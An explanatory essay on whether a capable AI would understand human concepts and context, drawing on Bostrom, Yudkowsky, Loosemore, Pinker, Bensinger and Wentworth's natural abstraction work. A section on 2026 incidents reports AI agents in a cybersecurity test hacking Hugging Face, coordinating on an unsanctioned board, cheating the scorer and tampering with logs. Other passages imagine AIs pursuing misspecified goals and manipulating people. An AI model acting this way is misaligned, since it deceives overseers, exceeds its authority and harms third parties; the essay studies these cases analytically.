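# Would a highly capable AI necessarily understand human concepts and context as well as people do?

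## What the question asks

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether a very capable system would, simply because it is capable, have a good grasp of human concepts such as happiness, consent and harm. They also disagree about whether it would pick up the unstated context people use to work out what others mean by a request. This matters in practice because people instruct machines in ordinary language, or through goals and examples that stand in for it, and both leave out most of what the speaker takes for granted. The dispute is also philosophical, because nobody has a settled account of what a concept is or what it takes to understand one.

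A common example is the instruction "make us happy". In a 2014 summary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the philosopher John Danaher described a series of failures from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Programmers ask a powerful AI to make people smile, and it paralyses their faces. They forbid it to interfere with facial muscles, so it constantly stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. They then ask it to make people happy instead, and it puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of everyone's brain and leaves them running. Each result fits the wording of the request but would be unacceptable to the people who made it.

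Whether the machine has misunderstood depends on where things went wrong, which could be in any of four places.

### Four questions in one

Bostrom (2014) pointed out in *Superintelligence* that programming languages have no built-in term for happiness. A programmer who wanted to write it in as a goal would have to define the word, then define the words in the definition, and so on down to mathematical operators and memory addresses. This is a serious difficulty for the programmer, but it does not show that a computer can't hold the concept, since some pattern of numbers in the machine might do the job that the concept does in a human head.

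Even if an AI could in principle understand human concepts, whether a highly capable one would learn to is a separate question. A chess program can beat every human player without any concept of happiness, so skill at some tasks doesn't guarantee such understanding. People disagree about whether skill across a very wide range of tasks, many of which involve dealing with people, would guarantee it.

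It also matters when a system comes to understand human concepts. If the builders must fix its goal before it understands any language, its later, better understanding of happiness can't help them write that goal. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in California, made this point in an essay that Matthew Barnett quotes in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Bensinger argued that whatever the programmers failed to understand when they wrote the goal would keep shaping the system's behaviour long after it was intelligent enough to understand human values fully.

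A system that acquires the concept early enough may still not act on it. It might know that nobody meant electrodes and still have a goal that electrodes satisfy. The reading guide *Superintelligence 12* gives this as Bostrom's own answer to the puzzle.

Confusing these questions has caused disputes. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, describes an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which brings about whatever its user specifies. The user's mother is in a burning building. The device can't take instructions in English, so the user specifies that she should get as far as possible from the building's centre, and the gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. Some readers took the story as a prediction that advanced AI would be too stupid to understand a rescue. In a note of May 2024, Yudkowsky called that a misrepresentation. The Outcome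 Pump is not an AI, and he meant the story to show how much information it takes to specify what people value. That concerns what an AI would have to want, not what it could understand.

Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected AI to fail at understanding human values. He replies that its researchers also worried about value specification, the task of giving a usable function or description of which outcomes people would judge good. Understanding human values is not enough for that task, since a system that understood them perfectly might lie about them or stay silent.

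### Concepts, context and world models

A concept is a way of grouping things or situations that a mind uses to recognise, predict and reason about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) describes concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. It treats their role in categorisation and inference as fairly uncontroversial, but what kind of thing they are is still disputed. Some concepts, such as the haiku, come close to having a rule. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) says we expect someone who has that concept to define it, write a haiku on any topic, and tell whether any poem is one. Happiness has no such rule. People can tell in most cases whether a person is happy, but they argue about the rest, such as a man who is content only because he is deluded, and they could not write down the test they apply.

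Context is the unstated background, purposes and norms that determine what a person means by a word or an instruction. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, describes some small failures to grasp context in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022). To stop his robot vacuum cleaner from bumping into furniture, one programmer connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The vacuum cleaner started driving backwards. Mitchell also gives the subtler example of truthfulness. We want an AI assistant to be truthful, but we sometimes want it to withhold a truth to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them, and nobody can list those occasions in advance.

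A representation is an internal state, in a brain or a computer, that stands for something and that the system uses in processing it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a pattern of activity that researchers found inside Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. The pattern responded to pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge and to mentions of it in many languages, and it reached full strength only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the pattern to ten times its usual maximum, the model began to describe its own physical form as the bridge, so the pattern clearly affected the model's output and didn't merely correlate with the bridge. A representation is reasonable if it sorts new and unusual cases, as well as those already seen, much as people would.

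A world model is a system's internal account of how things are and what will happen, as distinct from its goals. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a more exact definition, restricted to how things are. Call the world W. An observation process α turns the world into data, and the first part of the network, f₁, turns the data into internal activity. The network contains a world model M if some simple function g, applied to that activity, gives the same result as a simple description φ applied to the world itself:

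φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α

One of their examples is a network that earlier researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which a single neuron turned out to track the writer's sentiment. Here φ is a human reader's judgment of how the reviewer felt, and g reads the value of that neuron. To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues say the network has *learned* the world model only if no equally simple function could have read it directly from the raw data. Separating pleased from displeased customers falls far short of having the concept of happiness, but the network still picked up this information about human feelings without anyone building it in.

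The ontology of a world model is the set of basic kinds of thing it uses to describe the world. One model of a hospital ward might describe it in terms of patients, pain and consent, and another in terms of cells and voltages. Both might predict the ward's future well, but only the first would contain something that a goal about consent could obviously refer to.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network is a large collection of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by adjustable weights, adds them up, and passes on a result. Engineers usually start with random weights. They give the network an example, measure how far its output is from the desired one (the loss), and use an algorithm to adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. They repeat this an enormous number of times. A language model's examples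 come from text. The network receives a passage and must predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. Developers commonly then train the model on sample answers and on people's ratings of its replies. Inside the network, each token becomes an embedding, a list of numbers that can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Training tends to place tokens that appear in similar contexts near one another, and certain directions in the space come to match properties or relationships, such as that between a country and its capital.

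No one writes concepts into the network during this procedure, and the task of predicting text doesn't determine how the network does it. If telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge helps to predict the next word, training will push the network towards drawing that distinction. But a sceptic may suppose, as Beckmann and Queloz explain, that the network in effect counts how often "dog" or "cat" follows "The best pet is a". One model can contain both kinds of mechanism, so an embedding for "happiness" proves little until someone finds out what the network does with it. Li and colleagues add that plain statistics of which words occur together already contain rough versions of directions like the one from country to capital, before any network processes them.

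### Three tests of understanding

*Beyond World Models* (2025) notes that philosophers have no agreed definition of understanding and that imposing one would only give false precision. In practice, people who say that an AI does or does not understand happiness are applying one of three tests, and a system can pass one but fail another.

One test of understanding is whether the system can predict what people will say and do. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) shows how far prediction can go without much insight. The astronomer Tycho Brahe could predict where Mars would soon be by interpolating from his records, though he had no principled grasp of the pattern behind the numbers. Johannes Kepler understood more because he derived his predictions from elliptical orbits and three laws of motion. An AI with a vast record of human conversation might understand happiness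 only in the way Brahe understood the motion of Mars. It could predict how people will answer a questionnaire about their lives but have no idea what to say about a new drug that removes all worry and ambition.

Sorting is a harder test because the system must classify new cases as people do. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008) describes a learner trained on photographs labeled as smiles or not, with frowns, cats and a boat among the negatives. The learner later encounters a microscopic smiley face built out of molecules. The photographs are equally consistent with labeling this object a smile or not a smile. A person who wanted machines to produce smiles would say at once that it does not count as one, but the learner could not work that out from the photographs alone.

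The remaining test compares the internal representations of two systems. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2025) defines representational alignment as the extent to which those representations agree. Researchers typically present the same items to both systems and compute a representational similarity score, which measures how closely the systems match in which items they represent as near to or far from each other. If people place grief closer to sorrow than to boredom, for example, researchers can check whether a network does too.

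A system can pass a test of its behaviour and fail a test of its internal representations. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every next board position in noughts and crosses from a lookup table, and it would be odd to say that such a program has a model of the game. In the other direction, Sucholutsky and colleagues list as an open problem whether making two systems' representations more similar also makes their behaviour more similar.

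### How strong is "necessarily"?

A superintelligence is a system much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If recognising happiness or consent is a cognitive task, then a superintelligence can do it almost by definition. The word "nearly" allows exceptions, and, more importantly, we can't learn from the definition which machines will meet it. Some other definitions of intelligence don't mention human concepts. For example, Stuart Russell, whom Mitchell quotes in Quanta Magazine, counts an entity as intelligent, roughly, if it chooses actions that it can expect to achieve its objectives, given what it has perceived.

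A more interesting claim is that any capable mind in our world would come to understand human concepts, regardless of what it was made of or had learned from. This would have to hold even for a machine trained on telescope and particle physics data that contained almost nothing about people. Experiments on today's language models cannot establish this by themselves, since they all learned from human writing.

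The most modest claim is that systems trained on large amounts of human text, images and feedback do, in practice, come to understand human concepts as they grow more capable. Researchers can test this, and much of the recent evidence is relevant to it. Even if the claim is true, we could infer little from it about systems trained in other ways.

### From hand-written goals to language models

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist, proposed that machines first learn to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build what they learned into more powerful machines as their values. Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* attacked that plan. Six years after that essay, Bostrom still posed the problem as one of expressing happiness in computer code. Language models changed the argument. Barnett wrote in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 generally did what he intended,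 not what he literally asked, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. He also quotes one of Yudkowsky's colleagues, who conceded that neither of them had expected AI to have such command of language so early. In 2022 Mitchell had called the grasp of humanlike concepts AI's most important open problem.

There are four competing views. The first is that capability brings understanding. The second is that the world itself supplies concepts that any capable learner will come to share. The third, which opposes both, is that a superintelligence would think in different concepts from ours. The fourth is that performance can exceed understanding in present systems and perhaps in later ones. Some of these views are compatible. For instance, a person could hold that the world supplies every learner with the concept of a tree, but that a superintelligence would still divide up what we call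 happiness in its own way.

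## The view that capability brings understanding

An AI that could run a company, win a war or stop its owners from switching it off would have to deal with people. The view that capability brings understanding starts from this observation. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. People are part of the environment in which a powerful AI would act.
2. A system that plans well in that environment must predict what people will do.
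3. It can't predict people well without grasping their concepts and intentions.
4. So a system too dull to grasp these is too dull to be dangerous.

People who use this argument usually extend it into a dilemma for anyone who tells stories like the one about electrodes. They say that if the machine doesn't understand what people mean by happiness, people will outwit it, and if it does understand, it won't make the mistake. The four steps support only the first half of this dilemma.

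Hibbard gave an early version of this argument in 2006, in a reply to Yudkowsky that Richard Loosemore (2014) quotes in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*. Yudkowsky had worried that a superintelligence built to produce smiles would fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard objected that this machine would have to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

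The psychologist Steven Pinker made the same point more broadly in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* (2019). He describes scenarios in which an AI floods a town to maintain the water level behind a dam, turns the universe into paper clips, or puts everyone on a dopamine drip to make them happy. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require an AI brilliant enough to transmute elements and rewire brains, but so dim that it wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. They also require people clever enough to build such a machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it. Pinker holds that interpreting a speaker's intentions in context and choosing the action that best satisfies conflicting goals are part of intelligence, so engineers could not build a superintelligence and forget to include these abilities.

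By Pinker's definition, a machine without these abilities isn't superintelligent. But it might still be extremely good at chemistry, and it could harm people whether or not we call it intelligent. Pinker comes close to admitting this in a Quillette interview, *There's Nothing Mystical About the Idea that Ideas Change History* (2023). He calls systems that pursue one goal at all costs "artificially stupid", but allows that a neural network trained on a single goal might be stupid in this way.

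### Loosemore's charge of incoherence

Loosemore, who was at Wells College, gives the most developed version of the argument. He claims that the machine in these stories contradicts itself. He has objected to readers who took him to be saying only that a machine too dumb to understand friendliness is too dumb to be dangerous.

The "Maverick Nanny" of Loosemore's title is a machine programmed to maximise human pleasure that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He also discusses a variant by Luke Muehlhauser, published by MIRI, in which a superintelligence rewires people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore says we would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed this, and he finds it odd to call a machine that proposes it superintelligent.

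He blames an assumption he thinks all the storytellers share, that the machine has a design he calls Canonical Logical AI. Such a machine stores its knowledge as statements built from symbols, each of which stands for something definite in the world, and it derives new statements by rules of logic. Its goal is also a statement, such as "maximise human happiness". It scores possible states of the world against the goal and picks the plan with the highest expected score. The storytellers also assume what Loosemore calls the "doctrine of logical infallibility". The machine may attach a probability to a conclusion, but once it has reached one, it never considers that its reasoning might have gone wrong, so it carries on with the dopamine plan even when its engineers protest that the plan is absurd.

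Loosemore argues that no superintelligence could work like this, because it would know how unreliable its reasoning was. It would know that many abstract symbols have no clear reference. For example, it might not be able to point to an instance of "infelicity" and be sure that it was one. It would also know that new information overturns old beliefs, that its probabilities contain errors, that updates to its reasoning engine can have unexpected effects, and that limited resources sometimes force it to cut a search short. If the programmers then told it that the dopamine plan resulted from a design error, it could go ahead only by treating a conclusion it knew to be fallible as infallible. Loosemore thinks no coherent system could tolerate that contradiction.

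In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore argues that if the machine ignores overwhelming evidence of a mistake over the dopamine drip, it has probably done the same thing throughout its development. He asks how such a machine could have become superintelligent.

More surprisingly, Loosemore claims that the machine would get itself repaired. Its developers would recruit it to help with its own redesign long before they gave it access to any dopamine, and it would tell them that its reasoning engine contained a contradiction. It would recommend a different design, which Loosemore calls swarm relaxation, in which large numbers of simple elements, many with no clear meaning of their own, adjust to one another to satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. The machine's goals would take the same form, so no single badly worded statement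 could control everything it did. It would recommend the change because it predicted its own instability, so it wouldn't need to share any human values. Loosemore believes that human minds already work this way, and he counts about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences in existence and no logical ones.

In the new design, what Loosemore calls checking code would also make the final decision on each plan, by comparing it with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered such a check and thought it a very good idea, but he warned that a machine trying to maximise its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore answers that a machine required to ask before acting would have to ask before it rewired anyone. It would skip the question only if its designers had ranked efficiency above asking, and they could rank it lower. That is a good reply to the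 example, but the designers would still have to write "ask first" in such a way that a misleading question doesn't count as asking.

The contradiction is weaker than Loosemore thinks. A machine can accept that any of its beliefs might be wrong and still go ahead with the dopamine drip. Suppose its programmers wrote a formula that scores the world by the level of dopamine in human brains, and they now protest that they wanted something else. The machine can believe them completely and agree that the formula doesn't express what they wanted. But it chooses its plans by their score on the formula, and the programmers have given it no evidence against its belief that the dopamine plan scores highest.

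Something similar happens with ordinary software. The mathematician George Dantzig once used an optimisation program to design a weight-loss diet, and it called for 500 gallons of vinegar. The calculation was sound, but the formula left out most of what makes a diet possible to eat. A program with more or less confidence in its arithmetic would still have recommended the vinegar.

Loosemore's argument does work against the scenario as Muehlhauser worded it, though. Muehlhauser described a machine that its makers had successfully designed to have benevolent motives. If a machine really has the goal of making people happy, in the ordinary sense of the word and with the details left open to inquiry, then people's protests are evidence about how to achieve that goal, and ignoring them would be incoherent. The argument still fails against a machine whose goal is a fixed formula.

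The points about the machine's past and its self-repair also fail against that machine. It never ignored evidence about chemistry, engineering or human psychology, so it need not have a record of blunders. It has a good reason to fix errors in its reasoning, because they lower its score. It has no such reason to replace the formula, because pursuing a new one would usually lower its score on the old one.

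### Knowing and caring

Bensinger made this distinction central to his reply to Loosemore. He imagines summoning a superintelligent genie and wishing for his values to be fulfilled, with disastrous results. The genie can't have been too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it, because then it wouldn't be a superintelligence, and nobody built it to hate him. He concludes that it doesn't care what he meant. On this account, a superintelligence would understand our values accurately, perhaps better than we do, but understanding them wouldn't make them its goals. It could predict that its programmers would be horrified by what it was about to do and wish they had written different code, and still do it.

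It is ordinary to understand something without caring about it. A con artist understands very well what his victim hopes for and makes his living by exploiting it. People know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, yet they still use contraception.

Bensinger also argues that greater capability should bring understanding of people but not friendliness towards them. The ability to manipulate many kinds of environment helps with nearly every goal, while friendliness towards people helps with hardly any. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips therefore has a reason to improve its model of people, at least as long as they can get in its way, but no comparable reason to adopt their goals.

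The two sides are closer than their tone suggests. Hibbard, Loosemore, Pinker and Bensinger would all expect a superintelligence to know that people don't want to live in jars, but they disagree about whether that knowledge makes the jars unlikely. Pinker's position is especially unclear. In the essay that calls the scenarios self-refuting, he also writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something." This is a good argument against people who assume that an intelligent machine would want to dominate us, his target there, but it applies just as well to the assumption that the machine would want what we meant. He told Quillette that an intelligent system will pursue whatever goals its makers program into it, which is more or less what Bensinger fears.

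If the machine knows what we mean, an obvious suggestion is to tell it to do what we mean. Bensinger's point about timing applies here too, since somebody has to program that instruction before the machine understands very much. He also doubts that there is a single problem of meaning with a single solution. Programming "follow the real meaning of my words" might turn out to be harder than programming a set of preferences directly.

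This reply applies only partly to language models. Bensinger was thinking of programmers who write a goal by hand, but developers train a language model's behaviour, and they can use the model's own command of language to do it. In constitutional AI, for instance, a model criticises and rewrites its answers in the light of written principles, and its developers then train it on the results. The model's understanding thus helps to shape its behaviour, a possibility that the story of the genie largely leaves out. It doesn't follow that a model trained like this will care about what people meant once it is working on its own for days at a time.

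### Agents that exceeded their scope in 2026

In 2026, developers and outside investigators reported several cases of AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, doing things nobody had authorised. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. The persistence that helped such models solve difficult, open-ended problems also gave them more opportunities to take unwanted actions. This model failed in ways OpenAI's existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it, built new tests, added monitoring that follows a whole course of action, and then restored limited access.

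The more serious case occurred in July, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe a multi-day hack that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between 7 and 13 July, according to Greenblatt's summary (2026), which has the same title. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for the test. They then spent days looking for ways to trick the scorer into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs.

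This is hard to explain as a misreading of the instructions. An agent that sincerely believed its instructions called for cheating would have no reason to trick the scorer or tamper with the logs. Those steps make sense if the agents expected an honest check to reject their results. At least one agent could also tell legitimate conduct from malicious conduct, since it declined to take part after concluding that another agent was uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face.

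The evidence isn't conclusive. An agent in a hacking test has some reason to think it is meant to break into things, and it could know that a scorer will reject a cheat without having any idea what the developers would have allowed. METR wants fuller investigations of such incidents, which the news site The Decoder reports would establish how an agent's reasoning changed during the incident, whether it actively tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. Disregard for what the developers wanted still fits the facts known so far better than misunderstanding does.

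That is also a problem for Loosemore's view. These agents run on neural networks, which resemble his swarm relaxation systems more than the logical machine he criticised, because their knowledge is spread across many units that mean little individually. He predicted that swarm relaxation systems would be inherently stable. Nobody has built exactly the design he had in mind, but the move away from hand-written logic has not by itself produced systems that stay within their instructions.

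### Testing the premises

An AI could know what people want without caring about it. This undermines the claim that a very capable AI would be safe, but not the claim that it would understand us, which depends on the premises about people and prediction.

People are part of the environment of a machine that trades, negotiates or governs, but they hardly figure in the work of one that proves theorems or designs turbines. A machine could be superhuman at either of those tasks with almost no model of a human being, and it could still be dangerous. The controller in Pinker's example of the dam needs to know only about water, and it can drown a town without outwitting anybody if someone connects it to the sluice gates. Pinker would answer that engineers test such things before they connect them. They usually do, but that gives us a reason to trust the engineers without showing that the controller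 understands drowning.

Pinker's own account of intelligence makes the difficulty worse. He describes intelligence as a set of gadgets, or modules that hold knowledge of how to pursue particular goals in particular domains. Computers may take on some human problems, such as recognising faces, and ignore others, such as charming a mate. If so, a machine with excellent gadgets for engineering might have none for understanding consent, and it is not clear why every capable machine would have one for interpreting a speaker's intentions.

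Bensinger agrees with him that the skills are separate, but for different reasons. He points out that rewriting software productively and working out what humanity really wants are different abilities, and that people have the first without the second. He thought a machine might need only the programming skill to begin improving itself. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* generalises the point by rejecting the idea that intelligence in AI is a single linear quantity. On this view, excellent performance on one type of task doesn't justify assuming broad capacities beyond it, and we should expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious. If that is right, Loosemore can't infer from one spectacular blunder about happiness that the machine must have blundered everywhere else.

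This view is more plausible where a machine gets regular practice. A machine that negotiated with people every day and believed they would be content in jars would lose many negotiations, and its training or experience would correct that belief. But nothing would correct its mistaken beliefs about situations that never came up in its work.

A powerful planner might sometimes get its way without predicting people, by acting too quickly for anyone to respond, but Pinker gives a good reason to think that this would not take it far. A machine trying to improve itself would need faster processors, the infrastructure to run them, and robots to act on the world, and people would have to work to provide all of these. Getting people to cooperate that much against their own interests would take a detailed and durable model of how they think.

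The weakest premise is that predicting people requires having their concepts. The ancient astronomer Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets fairly well with a model that put the Earth at the centre, and a life insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year while knowing very little about any of them. Even Bensinger says only that something like our habit of explaining people by their beliefs and desires could be an efficient way to predict what they say. A machine with enough data might instead extrapolate from past behaviour. It would do well on familiar cases but become less reliable on stranger ones, where concepts like ours would start to be useful.

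A highly capable AI might also form a category that helps it predict people well but still differs from ours. In a discussion of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky imagined a machine that needs people to leave it alone while it pursues some project. It would be useful for the machine to group together everything that wins human approval, including honest help but also bribes, deception and appeals to national feeling. The machine could use this category with great skill, but the category would not be the concept of goodness.

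A defender of the premise could reply that a good enough predictor can always apply our concepts by predicting what people would say. To decide whether a new case counts as consent, for example, it need only predict whether people would call it consent. This is a serious reply, because a machine that predicted accurately would sort new cases as people do, whatever was going on inside it. But it would have to choose whose answers to predict, and under what conditions, because these can change the answers. People kept in jars would say they were happy, and people who know all the facts about a medical trial may judge its subjects' consent differently from people who know half of them. To choose the right conditions, the machine would need some of the understanding that prediction was supposed to replace.

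These exceptions rule out the strongest reading of "necessarily", on which any capable mind would come to understand human concepts whatever it had learned from. A conditional claim still holds. If a system deals with many people over a long period, in situations that are new to it, and gets its way as reliably as a skilled human would, then it must have something that serves most of the functions of our everyday concepts. Dealing with people in this way requires it, but a system that is brilliant at a different job may lack it. Even a system that has it will have it mainly for the kinds of cases that come up in its work. For example, it would know that nobody wants to live in a jar, but we could not infer that it would judge a drug that removes all worry and ambition the way people would.

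This argument isn't needed for the more modest claim that systems trained on human writing come to understand human concepts as they grow more capable. Those systems learn from text that uses our concepts, whether or not anyone asks them to manage people.

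## The view that the world supplies shared concepts

A machine that learned only from telescopes and particle detectors, with no human writing, might still form some human concepts, such as object, temperature and orbit, if the world is structured so that any learner does better by using them. John Wentworth, an independent AI safety researcher, has developed this idea into the natural abstraction hypothesis. A natural abstraction is a high-level summary that the world's structure makes useful to many different kinds of mind.

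Wentworth starts from the observation that few details of an object matter at a distance. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he gave the example of his water bottle, which contains around 10²⁴ particles. Six numbers are enough to describe its position, and a few more cover the lid. Someone across the room who wants to know whether the bottle will fall off the table needs those numbers and can ignore the particles. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, give the example of a mouse running from a cat. The cat's position and direction matter to the mouse from across the yard, but noise swamps the effects of each hair's movement before they could make any difference to it. According to Wentworth's more general telephone theorem, in a world like ours, where things act directly only on their neighbours, the only information that stays relevant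 over long distances is information that passes along almost perfectly intact.

The hypothesis makes one claim about the world and another about minds. The first is that most systems have a small summary containing nearly everything about them that is relevant to things far away. This is quite plausible. For example, an engineer can ignore the electrons in a computer chip and track voltages, then ignore the exact voltages and treat the chip as a logical circuit, and still predict what the program will do. Wentworth argues in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that something like this must often be true for science to work the way it does.

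The claim about minds is that many different kinds of mind will learn these summaries, and that most human concepts are among them. This is harder to establish. Chan, Lang and Jenner point out that it holds only if the useful summaries form a roughly discrete set. One observer of a gear might track its speed and another its temperature, but a third could track a weighted mixture of the two, and there are infinitely many weightings. If minds chose freely among them, any two minds would probably end up with slightly different concepts. Wentworth acknowledged to AXRP that his mathematics did not yet explicitly address which minds would converge.

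### Natural latents

Two minds can make exactly the same predictions and still have very different models inside, a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that guarantee a translation anyway. They treat a concept as a latent variable, a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but that isn't itself one of them. Call it Λ, and call two observed parts of the world X₁ and X₂. Λ is a natural latent if it has two properties. One is mediation, which means that the parts are independent once you know Λ:

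P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ then accounts for everything that either part could tell you about the other. The other property is redundancy, which means that you can work out Λ from either part alone:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, you can find the temperature of the whole by measuring any one region. Once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about the motions of molecules in one region from the exact motions of those in a distant one.

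For example, suppose someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and gets 612 heads, then flips it another 1,000 times. If you don't know the bias, you would now expect about 612 heads in the second batch. But if you already know that the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the first result gives you no further information about the second, so the bias has the mediation property. You can also estimate the bias from either batch, with a standard error of at most √(0.25/1000), or about 0.016. Two people who saw different batches would usually have estimates within four or five percentage points of each other. So the bias also has the redundancy property, but only approximately, because no finite number of flips determines it exactly.

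Other summaries of the same coin fail. A complete list of the first 1,000 flips trivially has the mediation property, but you can't work out the order of heads and tails in that list from the second batch. You can nearly always tell from either batch that "the coin favours heads", but that summary leaves the batches connected, because 900 heads in the first should still make you expect about 900 in the second, not just more than 500. The bias captures all the information the two batches share and leaves out the rest.

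Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob. It assumes that they divide the world into the same parts, X₁ and X₂, that they make the same predictions about those parts, and that each one's latent has the mediation property. Alice can then be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. A natural latent is enough because it is redundant, meaning that it can be learned from each part separately. Anything that can be learned this way must be part of what connects the two parts, and Bob's latent contains everything that connects them. A natural latent is also necessary because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ as his latent, and Alice can be sure of computing hers from either one only if hers is redundant. If Bob's latent is also natural, each latent is a function of the other.

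The theorem allows for some error, which matters because exact natural latents are rare. In an example from Wentworth and Lorell, a coin's bias is equally likely to take any value, and the question is which side came up more often in the first batch of flips. Someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer on average, compared with 1 bit for the toss of a fair coin. The theorem then implies that someone who knows only the bias has at most about 0.12 bits. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from coins close to fair.

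But this only guarantees that a translation exists, which is less than sharing a concept. Suppose Bob has memorised the first 1,000 flips and never thought about bias. Alice can compute the bias from his list by counting heads, so the theorem holds, but Bob doesn't have the concept. Similarly, a computer that stored every recorded conversation might hold the information needed to work out what consent is without having the concept. Wentworth and Lorell argue that a predictor with limited bandwidth will tend to represent the natural latent itself, because it is the smallest variable that suffices, but they offer this as an intuition, not a theorem. Wentworth had already said on AXRP that good performance alone wouldn't ensure this, since a system could encrypt its inputs, decrypt its outputs, and have what looks like noise in between.

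The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions also becomes less likely to hold as one of them becomes more capable. A superintelligence might predict the course of a disease far better than any doctor, in which case the theorem would not apply to those observations. It could still apply to simpler ones, because it doesn't require Alice and Bob to agree about everything.

### From coins to apples and promises

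The coin is an easy case because the parts are obvious and a single number, the bias, connects them. Even there, the way the flips are divided into parts matters. If each part were one flip, redundancy would fail badly, because one flip gives very little information about the bias.

With an apple, it is much less clear what the parts should be. Suppose they are photographs of its front and back. You can tell from either one that it shows an apple, but knowing this doesn't make the photographs independent, because if the front is small and red, the back probably is too. Adding size and colour to the latent would give you a description of this particular apple, not the concept of an apple. The parts could instead be different apples, and the latent could be whatever you can learn about the others from any one of them. This is closer to the ordinary concept, but you can learn more from a Granny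 Smith about other Granny Smiths than about apples in general. The structure of the world might support a concept at each of these levels, and nobody has shown that the mathematics picks out the level at which English has a word. Wentworth himself expects that physical concepts like "water bottle" will require a lot of data about our particular world as well as a theory of abstraction.

His best evidence about apples is that babies can learn the word from one or two examples. There are so many possible rules for sorting images into apples and non-apples that finding the right one by brute force would take, by his rough estimate, 2 to the power of a million examples. Babies must therefore have strong expectations about which groupings have a word, and he thinks natural abstractions would explain where those expectations come from. But a baby also has the same kind of brain as the adults who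 use the word, which would explain the result just as well. As Chan, Lang and Jenner say, similarities between human minds are only weak evidence about all minds.

The concept of a promise is harder still, because promises have no characteristic shape or chemistry. "I'll be there on Friday" may be a promise, a prediction or a threat, depending on who says it to whom and what they both take for granted. Redundancy is therefore doubtful, because neither the words alone nor the listener's later behaviour reliably shows whether anyone made a promise. But promises do have effects at a distance. People book flights and turn down other work because of them, so an observer who ignored promises would predict people's behaviour badly. Being a human invention does not count against the concept either. Chan, Lang and Jenner compare natural abstractions with what philosophers call natural kinds, categories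 that match real structure in the world rather than mere human convention. Philosophers dispute whether artefacts such as cars can be natural kinds, but cars are probably natural abstractions in the same way that trees are.

Even people who share a language don't always agree on such concepts. *Convergence of abstractions*, a short overview of the problem, contrasts "cat" and "pain", which people tend to share, with "freedom", which they apply differently to the same situation. An observer could predict these disagreements very well without having a concept of freedom that everyone would accept. The hypothesis is therefore strongest for concepts like temperature and weakest for some of those that matter most in instructions to a powerful machine.

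### Different purposes, different concepts

A common objection is that whether a summary is useful depends on what you want to do. *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, illustrates this with an imaginary game on a grid of 36 squares, each black or white. A player moves a cursor and can flip the colour of the square it is on. One system scores points for black squares in the top half and white squares in the bottom half. Another scores points for white squares around the rim and black squares in the middle. If both have the same view of the grid and too little memory to store a separate rule for each square, the first would probably group the squares into top and bottom, and the second into rim and middle. The essay claims that when systems do share concepts, this is almost entirely because the systems are similar. If we require similar senses, surroundings, constraints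 and goals before we expect agreement, the hypothesis becomes close to trivial.

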